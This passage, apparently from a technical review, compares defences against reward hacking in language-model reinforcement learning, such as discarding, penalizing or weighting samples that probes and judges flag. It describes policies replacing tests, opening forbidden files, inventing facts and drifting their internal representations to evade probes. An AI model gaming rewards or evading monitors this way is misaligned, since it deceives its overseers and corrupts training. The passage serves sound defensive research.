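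Trimming outliers or taking the median works as long as corrupted values are a minority and cause harm by being extreme. A verifier's rewards of 0 and 1 fit these conditions poorly. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the success is the outlier, so trimming removes it whether it is an exploit or an honest solution to a hard problem. If 12 of the 16 pass by using an exploit and the other four fail without cheating, the median is 1 and trimming a quarter of the group removes the four honest failures. Pollatos and colleagues therefore require the corrupted fraction, ε, to be below one half.

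### Discarding outlying gradients

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to policy gradients. Their starting point is natural policy gradient, which collects a batch of episodes in each iteration, fits a linear regression that predicts returns from features of the state and action, and adds the fitted coefficients to the policy's parameters. A few corrupted returns can distort the regression just as they distort an average. Filtered policy gradient therefore uses a robust regression method called SEVER, which discards samples:

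1. Fit the regression to the remaining samples and compute the gradient of each sample's error.
2. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
3. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. Stop if the average score is low enough. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score, discard the samples above it, and start again.

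The table shows how the policy's shortfall grows with ε, ignoring constants.

| Size of corrupted rewards | Method | Shortfall | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limit for any method | ε | 0.01 |
| Between 0 and 1 | No filter | √ε | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | Filter | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

Neither method requires knowing ε. The middle row applies to verifiers, because a verifier's rewards are always between 0 and 1. Ordinary natural policy gradient already has a guarantee for such rewards, and the filter's theorem doesn't improve on it. This theory supports discarding samples only when rewards can be arbitrarily large.

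The √ε bound is also proportional to the square root of the number of available actions, which Zhang and colleagues assume is small. A language model chooses among perhaps 150,000 tokens. With that many actions and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 39 even if every other constant is 1, while the best possible reward is only 1. The theorem also assumes that expected returns are linear in known features and that training starts from states similar to those a good policy would visit.

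Zhang and colleagues trained neural policies on six simulated robots and corrupted 1% of episodes. The attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Ordinary training failed on all six robots, while training with the filter did about as well as without an attack. When they raised the multiplier to 100, a running robot trained without the filter learned to run backward.

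On the hardest robot, the unfiltered policy still learned well with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, and the filter detected corrupted episodes less reliably when the attack was weaker. Missing a weak attack was harmless there because the corrupted share stayed at 1%. An exploit also looks weak by this standard because it earns the same reward as a genuine success, but it causes damage by becoming more frequent.

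### Down-weighting unfamiliar actions

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, study a simpler problem and get a sharper result. In each of K rounds, the learner picks an action described by a vector x of d numbers. The reward is a linear function of x, plus random noise and whatever the adversary adds after seeing the action. The learner's regret is the total expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

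The learner estimates the linear function from past rounds and picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The uncertainty of an action is

u = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

where Σ is the weighted sum of xxᵀ over past actions, plus a small constant on the diagonal. It is large if the learner has seen few similar actions. The sample then enters later regressions with weight

w = min(1, α/u)

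For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the constant is 1. An action unlike any the learner has tried has an uncertainty of 1 and gets a weight of 0.1. If earlier samples of an action have a total weight of 99, its uncertainty is 0.1 and it gets full weight.

The weight depends only on the action, so it doesn't identify corrupted rewards, but it limits the harm they can do. Changing a reward by c moves the estimate by at most about c × w × u, and the formula keeps w × u at or below α, so a total corruption of C contributes at most αC to the error. Without weights, the contribution can grow in proportion to C, and the learner has to widen its uncertainty bonus in every round to allow for it.

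Ignoring constants and logarithms, earlier methods had a regret of

d√K + dC√K

and the weights reduce it to

d√K + dC

With 10,000 rounds and a total corruption of 50, the two expressions give 5,100d and 150d. The second form is close to the best possible. Its dC term arises partly because the algorithm learns more slowly from unfamiliar actions.

To set α, the learner needs to know C or guess an upper limit on it. If the true corruption exceeds the guess, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it would if the learner had learned nothing. He et al. prove that every algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on clean data fails this way once the corruption is somewhat larger than √K.

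Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to nonlinear functions and to tasks with several steps. The weight is still min(1, α/u), but the uncertainty of a new input z is now

u = max over f of |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ wₛ(f(zₛ) − f̂(zₛ))²)

Here f̂ is the current estimate, f ranges over the functions that still fit the data, λ is a small constant, and the sum runs over past inputs zₛ with weights wₛ. An input is uncertain if functions that nearly agree on the past can disagree about it. For T episodes of H steps and total corruption C, the regret is

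√(T H E ln N) + C E

where N measures the size of the function class. E is its eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier values never settle the next one. As in the linear case, corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. But the bound is useful only if E is small. Ye and colleagues give examples for linear and quadratic functions and some related classes, which are far simpler than a language model.

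Even if the mathematics carried over, these weights would work poorly against an exploit, because each use makes the exploit more familiar and so raises its weight. In the example with α = 0.1, an exploit's weight rises from 0.1 to full weight after about 180 uses. The theorem accounts for this, since 180 undeserved rewards of 1 add 180 to C, but the trainer's assumed value of C would have to cover every use of the exploit during the whole run.

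Work on human feedback relies on the same assumption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) fixes each sample's weight before anyone labels the sample, so a false label can't influence its own weight. The method still assumes that the learner is given an upper limit on the number of false labels in advance.

### Forecasting what a sample would teach

Another approach replaces the limit on corruption with an assumption about the evaluator. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) consider how learning from a suspicious sample would change the policy. Their method works with learners that store transitions (each a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a buffer and train on them repeatedly.

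1. If the observed reward is close to what a learned reward model predicts, the method adds the transition to the buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the learner and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with frozen copies of the current reward model and value function.
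4. It admits the transition if the policy trained on it doesn't score lower. If it does score lower, the method discards the transition and restarts the episode.

If the frozen evaluator's estimate of any policy's true return is off by at most e, its estimate of the difference between two policies' returns is off by at most 2e. The method therefore rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2e, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2e, however many transitions are corrupted. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many admitted transitions.

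The method needs some initial data without reward hacking so the evaluator can learn to recognize progress. In four small grid worlds, the data came from versions of the task without the flaw. In three simulated robot tasks, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the flaw. On all seven tasks, the method did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners hacked the reward.

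To find out how much the gate contributed, Opryshko and colleagues tested a form of reward correction in which they froze the reward model after the initial training, replaced all later rewards with its predictions, and admitted every transition.

| Task | How the learner can cheat | True performance without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a tile worth +5 while moving the box the wrong way | Matched training on the true reward |
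| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | Collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Fell as the observed reward rose |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks worth +10 | Matched |
| Reacher | Hold a robot arm in a hidden spot for +50 | Matched |
| Ant | Hit the ground hard enough to upset a sensor | Matched on average, with one severe failure in ten runs |
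| HalfCheetah | Run with a low front end to upset a sensor | Matched |

In five of the seven tasks, a reward model trained on clean data was enough alone. Absent Supervisor gives the clearest evidence for the gate, because nine of the ten runs without it ended below the worst run on the true reward. Tomato Watering is less informative, because the gate there used a simulator that showed which tomatoes were really watered, and the version without the gate didn't have that information.

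Forecasting only one gradient step ahead didn't reliably prevent hacking. A single step barely changes the policy, so there is little to score. By the time the policy does change, both the value function and the evaluator meant to catch the exploit already assign it a high value. The forecasts in the grid worlds ran for 5,000 steps. Part of this problem may be specific to the grid-world learners, which always take the action with the highest estimated value and change their behavior only when the ranking changes. A language model's probabilities shift a little with every update, so a one-step comparison, like the one behind the learned weights for noisy labels, has at least some change to measure.

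Opryshko and colleagues also tried penalizing the rejected transitions instead of discarding them. This worked less well because the penalized transitions stayed in the buffer and the forecast copies learned from them to avoid the exploit too, so the forecasts no longer showed what a new exploit would lead to. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward, without any forecast, also failed to reach the best performance, because some of those transitions were useful.

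On the robot tasks, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Running two forecasts for each suspicious rollout would take far more compute with a large language model, though a trainer could run them for groups of similar rollouts instead. The evaluator is a more basic limitation, because if the reward model already overrates an exploit, the forecast that uses it gets the higher score and the gate lets the exploit in.

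### When the policy controls the corruption

The bounds for filtering and weighting apply to an exploit only if its total use stays within the assumed budget. An exploit's rate depends on what the policy learns, unlike the rate of random errors, which is fixed. In the toy model, the exploit rises from 1% to 9% of rollouts, which triples a bound that grows with √ε, and its share approaches 100% on prompts that the policy can't solve honestly.

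How far the share of corrupted feedback rises depends on whether the policy can find the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe verifiers that wrongly accepted outputs with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the feature was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. In another experiment they cover, a judge accepted wrong outputs, most of them empty, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a trainer could hardly have chosen in advance one value of ε that fit all ten.

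Researchers can at least measure the corrupted share in a controlled setting. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on rewards from deliberately flawed verifiers and also scored every rollout with an exact verifier. Compared with training on exact rewards, one verifier that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and a second one lowered it more.

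Pollatos and colleagues study a setting where rewards and transitions depend on the policy, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. They retrain the policy repeatedly on trimmed data and prove that it settles near a stable policy, with an error proportional to √ε. But they still assume that the adversary corrupts at most a fraction ε of every batch, however the policy changes the task.

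Moya and colleagues come closer to modeling an exploit, because in their model the exploits' share of accepted answers depends on the policy. In a small simulated task, correctness rose along with the reward when that share started at 10%. Correctness rose and then fell when the share started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. This matches the hack bias described earlier.

They also prove that a correction based on the training record alone can't be reliable, because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are exploits. If correct answers and exploits swapped roles, an update that had made exploits less likely would make correct answers less likely instead. This rules out a general guarantee for any trimming rule, weight or KL penalty computed only from that record. The robust methods have stronger guarantees because they assume that the corruption is limited, and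 that assumption is itself information about which answers are correct.

Audits can supply the information instead. For the correction based on audited answers, Moya and colleagues prove a limit on the exploits' share q of accepted answers at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−st) q(0) + (D/4s)(1 − e^(−st))

Here s is the strength of the correction and D is an upper limit on the pressure toward exploits. With s = 2 and D = 0.4, a share that starts at 30% must eventually fall to about 5% or less. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one doesn't assume that the corrupted share is small. It requires the full audit coverage mentioned earlier and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training.

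Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the trainer audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

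Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the one main exploit was available on every prompt, so even a small sample kept including examples of it. A policy with many rare exploits would be harder to cover.

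## Which treatment has worked best in training experiments?

In most direct comparisons, penalizing suspicious samples has suppressed reward hacking more reliably than discarding them. The main exceptions are penalties so large that they drown out the task reward, and penalties from a probe that the policy learns to evade. There is much less evidence on fractional weights. Most experiments use models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and exploits the researchers knew about in advance.

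### Discarding every exploit

Wong and colleagues compared penalties with discarding in two studies. In the first, from 2025, they trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on programming exercises with the run_tests() loophole, using three random seeds per setting. Without treatment, the trained policy hacked about 79% of the test exercises, and in another 14% it solved the exercise but still replaced the tests.

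One experiment measured what a perfect detector could achieve by using the real tests to identify exploits. Penalizing the exploits kept hacking at about 0%, the level before training. When they were discarded instead, hacking rose to 0.9%, even though no exploit's reward entered an update.

They attribute this result to closely related behavior that discarding left in place. The detector flagged a program only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests but failed even their own version stayed in training, as did programs that replaced the tests and also solved the exercise. The latter earned the full reward, so the update reinforced everything in them, including the fake test function.

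Discarding exploits also makes fake tests look more successful than they are. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of solving the exercise whether or not it replaces the tests, and every fake test function lets everything pass. Of 100 programs with fake tests, 20 are correct and 80 are exploits. If the trainer discards the exploits, the remaining programs with fake tests all earn 3.5, while honest programs average 1.1, so the update strongly favors writing fake tests. If the trainer instead penalizes the exploits by 3, they stay in the group with a reward of 0.5, and programs with fake tests also average 1.1, which gives them no advantage. In real training, some fake tests fail, and those programs stay in the group with a low reward, which weakens the distortion from discarding.

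The problem was worse in the second study, from November 2026, which used ten seeds and 400 steps. With a perfect detector and discarding, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs. If hacking breaks out in 40% of runs, there is about a 22% chance of seeing no outbreak in three runs, so the low rate in 2025 may have been partly luck. The earlier runs were also half as long. Wong and colleagues suggest combining discarding with a sensitive detector, which also flags many of the programs that only attempt the exploit.

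Even flagging every use of the loophole may not be enough. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy reads the numbers from one file. A second file contains the target, but the instructions forbid opening it. The prompt gives only a range for the target, but the target is always the lowest number in that range, so the policy can also succeed honestly by learning this pattern.

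Without treatment, the share of rollouts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Removing all of those rollouts before computing advantages prevented this in only one of three runs.

The filter also removed correct solutions that cheated, so they can't explain the two failures. But honest rollouts have to open the file with the numbers, and rewarding them could make the model more likely to open files in general. That would be an example of the leakage in Moya and colleagues' equation, but Fel and colleagues didn't test for it.

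A penalty worked much better. It changed each rollout's reward from r to r − λs, where s is the rollout's highest suspicion score at any token, standardized within the group of 32, and λ is at most 0.4. Rollouts with below-average scores therefore get a bonus. Suppose 15% of a group opens the forbidden file and the scores fall into two clear clusters. With λ at 0.4, the reward for a successful cheat falls from 1 to about 0.05 and the reward for an honest failure rises from 0 to about 0.17, so cheating earns less than failing honestly.

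Every version of this penalty stopped the cheating within about ten updates, and the final policies solved 96% to 98% of the tasks without cheating. A penalty based on a random direction in the network had no effect. The learned penalty's success is more striking because it relied on a learned score, while the filter used exact information about which rollouts had opened the file.

The difference carried over to chess puzzles that the policies had never trained on, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes. The rate was 99% after ordinary training on Countdown and at most 0.4% after training with the penalty.

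### Detectors that make mistakes

The 2025 study also tried two realistic detectors. One was a simple probe trained on exploits of the run_tests() loophole and two similar loopholes. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge.

| Detector | Discarding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.9% hacking | About 0% hacking |
| Probe | One of three runs hacked | 0% hacking |
| Judge | Two of three runs hacked | Partial protection |

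Across all detectors, including some with simulated errors, hacking passed 20% in four discarding runs and one penalty run. Most runs ended either close to zero or between 40% and 60%, so the average of three runs depends heavily on whether one of them ends in the higher range. These counts favor penalties, as do the results with a perfect detector, but they are too small to show how much better penalties are.

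The penalty run that failed used a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, and the penalty was too small to make up for the exploits the detector missed.

Discarding failed differently in one of the runs with the judge. The policy's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge began to flag nearly every rollout. Discarding the flagged rollouts left so few that a handful of exploits the judge had missed could steer the update.

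A penalty offers some protection in this situation because the flagged exploits stay in the group. Suppose a group of 16 contains 15 exploits and one honest failure, and the detector misses one of the exploits. Discarding the flagged exploits leaves two rollouts, with an advantage of +1 for the missed exploit and −1 for the honest failure. With a penalty of 3, the missed exploit gets +3.87, but the other 14 exploits get −0.26 each. The advantages of all 15 exploits add up to +0.26, compared with +1 under discarding.

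### How strong should the penalty be?

In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared discarding flagged rollouts, giving them a fixed penalty, and penalizing rollouts in proportion to their suspicion scores, which lowers the reward for nearly every rollout. They also varied the detector's threshold and the size of the penalty, which ranged from half to twice the 3.0 reward for passing the tests.

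The detectors were the coding probe described earlier and a Qwen3 235B judge. A run counted as a failure if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the policy gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training.

Runs failed less often in setups where the average penalty during the first 20 steps was larger relative to the rest of the reward, with a correlation of −0.65 between this ratio and the failure rate. Small or rare penalties didn't stop hacking at all. In those runs, exploits still increased the reward after the penalty, so the policy didn't have to evade the detector.

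Discarding had a different benefit, which concerns the policy's internal representations. When a probe's score determines a penalty, training can change these representations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues call this representation drift, and measure it by running the same text through the trained policy and the original model and comparing the probe's scores.

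Runs that discarded suspicious samples showed no drift. Some of them still hacked, using programs that the probe would have misjudged from the start. Larger penalties went with more drift, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.24, so the penalty's relative size explains about 6% of the variation in drift. Discarding brought no benefit with the judge.

Strong proportional penalties caused another kind of failure. When the maximum penalty was twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the policy stopped trying to solve the exercises and produced things like a function that returned its input, a program that printed "Hello, world!" or an empty answer.

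The rewards explain why. At that setting, the average penalty was close to 3, so a typical correct program's reward fell from 3.5 to about 0.5, and a typical failed program's fell to about −2.5. In one degenerate run, a function that returned its input unchanged had a suspicion score of 0.03, so with a maximum penalty of 6 its reward would be about 0.3. The update would then strongly favor this function over an honest attempt that failed, and a correct solution would earn hardly more than the function. Only 12 of the paper's 670 training runs collapsed this way, and two of those 12 used a different reward design.

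*RLVP* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the policy received no reward for completing the task, only a penalty, and task success fell to zero in every run. Fel and colleagues saw a similar problem when the reward consisted entirely of a harmfulness score. After long training, the policy wrote moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores.

Their Countdown penalty guards against this by shrinking when the task rewards within a group are similar and disappearing when they are all equal, so suspicion alone never causes an update.

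### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also tested their conclusions on two tasks with other exploits. In medical chat, the policy gets full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In biography writing, the reward weights the amount of detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so the policy can earn more reward by inventing facts.

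The experiments began with a basic penalty for each detector. The improved setups both used a lower threshold and easier training problems. The probe setup also switched from a penalty to discarding suspicious samples, while the judge setup used a stronger judge. The figures show the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a detector.

| Task | Detector | Basic penalty | Improved setup |
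|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved setups reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Each change contributed to the result, so this is evidence for discarding samples flagged by a probe. The lower threshold also mattered, because a stricter one that flagged about 10% of honest answers caught only 18% of exploits. The lower threshold caught 75% of exploits but flagged 48% of honest answers.

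With biographies, discarding did slightly worse than a penalty. The main problem was that the probe caught only about 30% of the exploits that emerged as hacking became common, compared with 68% in a test before training.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes an intermediate stage of this research, which used only the coding and medical environments. Hacking didn't increase significantly in the best setups, but results varied between training runs.

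### Why the two studies give different advice

The 2025 results favor penalties, while the 2026 paper recommends discarding suspicious samples when the detector is a probe. Much of the difference comes from the probes. The 2025 probe was trained on exploits of the same loophole, and on test data it scored an exploit higher than an honest rollout 99% of the time. The main coding probe in 2026 was trained on unrelated data and did so only 84% of the time.

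The quality of the probe also affected how it compared with a simulated detector that made random mistakes. In the 2025 experiments, a penalty based on the probe led to 0% hacking, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. A penalty based on a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time led to an average of 15% hacking. In the 2026 experiments, the simulated detectors did as well as the real ones or better. When Wong and colleagues returned to a probe trained on run_tests() exploits, penalties again suppressed hacking, though representations still drifted in runs with new seeds.

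The studies also differ in what they count as harm. The 2025 study mainly measured whether the policy hacked and how well it could program. The 2026 paper also treats drift as a problem, because a probe that training has undermined may miss exploits later. It recommends discarding suspicious samples largely to prevent drift. The two studies mostly agree on hacking itself, because stronger pressure from the detector led to fewer hacked runs in both.

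A probe can stay mostly accurate when its score is used as a penalty. In the Countdown experiments, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to between 87% and 90% when its score affected only the reward, but to 57% when training could also adjust the network directly to lower the score.

A trainer can also keep the penalty and avoid drift by computing the suspicion score with a separate, frozen model, since training can't change that model's representations. Fel and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B. This version stopped the cheating on Countdown as well as the other versions did, and on the chess puzzles it had the highest rate of honest solutions, 71% compared with 48% to 60% for the others. The policy could still learn to write text that the frozen model misjudges, so this removes only one way of evading the detector.

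### Discarding padded reasoning

Discarding has worked on a milder problem than reward hacking. Reasoning models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to train models to stop doing this.

To label padding, the researchers interrupted a model after each reasoning step and asked for an immediate answer. Every step after the first correct answer counted as padding. They trained a probe on these labels, then ran each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model and scored it with the probe. If a rollout's average score reached a threshold, they set both its reward and advantage to zero.

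This differs slightly from the forms of discarding described earlier, because flagged rollouts still count as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation. Take a group of eight with one concise correct answer, three padded correct answers and four wrong ones. The concise answer gets an advantage of +2.65, each wrong answer gets −0.38, and the padded answers get 0. The advantages add up to +1.13, so their average is positive. Under the replicator rule, this makes the padded answers less likely, as a mild penalty would. Removing them from the group entirely would give the concise answer an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. These add up to zero, so the padded answers would not become less likely.

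The clearest improvement was on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the policy was an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. The probe classified 26.7% of answers as padded after ordinary training and 7.6% after training with the filter. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 49% of answers free of padding after ordinary training and 73% with the filter.

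The other results are weaker. On a tool-use task, the measure of padding fell from 52.7% to 46.8%, which is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, a reported reduction of about 100% amounts to roughly three answers out of 500. Each condition had only one training run.

Parekh and Goyal also tried a length penalty, which raised the share of padded answers on LiveCodeBench to 37.4%. This result doesn't show that discarding works better than penalties in general, because the length penalty didn't use the probe.

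Padding is also easier to remove than an exploit. A concise correct answer earns as much reward as a padded one, but on a hard exercise, an exploit may be the policy's only way to earn the full reward.

### Discarding exploits before reinforcement learning

A trainer can also discard exploits from a fixed set of examples that the model will imitate. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this partway through training. In their mathematics and programming tasks, a disguised hint in the prompt gave away the answer. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers from the policy and kept the ones that the verifier accepted. Then they discarded suspected exploits and fine-tuned the policy on the rest.

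Their detector measures how training on an answer would change the network:

1. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to five layers and computes the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to them.
2. It compresses the gradient into a shorter vector, the fingerprint.
3. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the exploits.

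The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The figures are percentages of test problems it truly solved, meaning its answer stayed correct even when the hint was wrong. TRACE is an earlier detector that cuts the model's reasoning short to check how soon the model can give the rewarded answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the hints | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
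| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Then fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Then fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 48.4 | 36.5 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from stopping early. Compared with a random selection, the fingerprint filter added 5.1 points in mathematics and 7.4 in programming. A poor filter can do harm. In programming, fine-tuning after filtering with TRACE left the policy worse than before. On a set of logic questions, where the exploit was guessing among a few possible answers, accuracy was 53.5% with the fingerprint filter and 48.3% with a random selection.

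This kind of fine-tuning only imitates the selected answers, so it can't teach the policy to avoid an exploit. Wang and colleagues also didn't resume reinforcement learning with the hints in place to see whether hacking returned.

*Countdown-Code* removed all exploits from the fine-tuning examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. Flat penalties during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20%, and the true reward continued to rise. Cleaning the data therefore prevented hacking at least as well as penalizing it later.

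That approach works best if the model would otherwise learn the exploit from the examples. Clean starting data can't prevent a policy from finding an exploit on its own. Qwen3-4B attempted the run_tests() exploit in only 0.09% of its answers before reinforcement learning, and it still learned to rely on the exploit.

### Do fractional weights work?

*From Rebound to Remedy*, the first version of Wu and Tang's paper, contains a small test of fractional weights with Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B as the policies. The paper tests the additive and multiplicative reward changes described earlier and measures how often the trained policy hacks test exercises.

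Whether the multiplicative rule is a weight or a penalty depends on the strength setting, α. At α = 2 the multiplier is negative, so the rule is a penalty, while at α = 1 the multiplier is between 0 and 0.5, so the rule is a weight.

The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini. The middle columns are calculations that assume each group has only two suspicion scores, a high one for exploits and a low one for everything else. They show what an exploit earns when half the group are exploits, and how common exploits can be before they earn more than an honest failure, which earns 0.5.

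| Change to the reward | Exploit's reward | Exploits earn less than failures while they make up | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | No share of the group | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | Less than 24% | 84.0% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | Less than 31% | Over 50% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.6 | Any share below 100% | 24.9% |

The calculated limits put the rules in the same order as the measured hacking rates. With a fractional multiplier, exploits become worth more than honest failures once they make up about a quarter of the group, so the policy has an incentive to keep using them on exercises it can't solve. The paper attributes the multiplicative rule's success to its focus on rollouts with high rewards. But the same rule barely worked at half the strength, which suggests that the change of sign matters more.

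The results for Llama-3.2-3B follow the same pattern where the paper reports them. Hacking was 78.9% without treatment, 47.8% with the additive rule and 15.1% with the multiplicative rule at α = 2.

The paper must be wrong in saying that the suspicion score uses the network's state at the last token of the prompt. That state is the same for every answer to the prompt, so all the scores in a group would be equal and neither rule would change any reward. The code presumably uses the state at a token in the answer.

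None of these experiments compares giving flagged rollouts a fractional weight with discarding the same rollouts. The test with α = 1 comes closest, but the paper has no discarding run. The test also multiplies the reward, which can push a suspicious success below the group average, unlike a fractional weight on the advantage.

Discarding with an imperfect detector provides some indirect evidence about constant weights. Discarding with the coding probe at its usual threshold gives exploits an average weight of about one half, as calculated earlier. Hacking still emerged in some of those runs, as the toy model predicts for such a weight. But the policy could also learn to produce more of the exploits that the probe missed, so these runs don't isolate the effect of a constant weight.

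A direct test would use the same detector and seeds, with a weight of 0.3 for flagged rollouts in one set of runs and 0 in the other. It would need many runs, because hacking tends to either take over a run or stay rare in it. If hacking broke out in 40% of runs with one treatment and 70% with the other, researchers would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

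## Can the policy exploit the cases the detector is unsure about?

Whether hacking takes over a run depends partly on what an exploit earns on average, including the times when the detector misses it. If an unflagged exploit earns R, the penalty is λ and the detector's recall is q, the average is

R − qλ

In the 2025 study's failed penalty run, the simulated detector caught 90% of exploits, but the policy still gained by cheating on exercises it couldn't solve. A flagged exploit kept only the 0.5 reward for compiling and a missed one received the full 3.5, so exploits averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. By about step 100, exploits made up a fifth of the batch.

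Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. For example, a group of 16 samples might contain six honest failures and ten exploits, one of which the detector missed. With a penalty of 3, the missed exploit gets an advantage of +3.87 and every other sample gets −0.26, so the ten exploits' advantages total +1.55. With a penalty of 4, the missed exploit gets +3.40, each flagged exploit −0.63 and each honest failure +0.38. The exploits' total falls to −2.27, but the missed exploit is still strongly reinforced.

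Honest rollouts pay the penalty too when the detector flags them by mistake. Let f be the false positive rate and p the share of honest attempts that solve the exercise. Hacking then pays less than honest work if

λ > 3(1 − p) / (q − f)

where 3 is the reward for passing the tests. The table applies this to the detectors that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, with the error rates they measured before training. The 35% in the last column is roughly how often honest attempts succeeded when hacking broke out.

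| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty needed if p = 0 | Penalty needed if p = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Probe, low threshold | 0.88 | 0.40 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Probe, middle threshold | 0.51 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Probe, high threshold | 0.13 | 0.01 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

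The usual penalty was 3 and the largest was 6. At a penalty of 3, only the 90% simulated detector passes the test, and only on exercises the policy can sometimes solve.

A weight between 0 and 1 never reaches break-even, because it can't change an advantage's sign. With a recall of 0.9, a weight of 0.3 for flagged rollouts and a weight of 1 for the rest, exploits get an average weight of 0.37. Perfect recall would only lower that to 0.3.

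### What happens as the penalty grows

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the penalty while training Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. The policy had three turns per problem and couldn't change the test file, so its exploits were programs that printed the expected outputs or treated the visible test inputs as special cases. The prompt said that such programs counted as success. Without that permission, the original model used these shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts, so the training runs started from a policy that was unusually likely to exploit the tests.

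The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The paper's own detector read the policy's internal states while it wrote code. It was compared with a self-report probe, which adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", then reads the network's state at the end. In the runs below, some training problems had a deliberately wrong expected output, so no honest program could pass them.

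| Penalty λ | Cheating share of passing solutions, own detector | Cheating share, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% |

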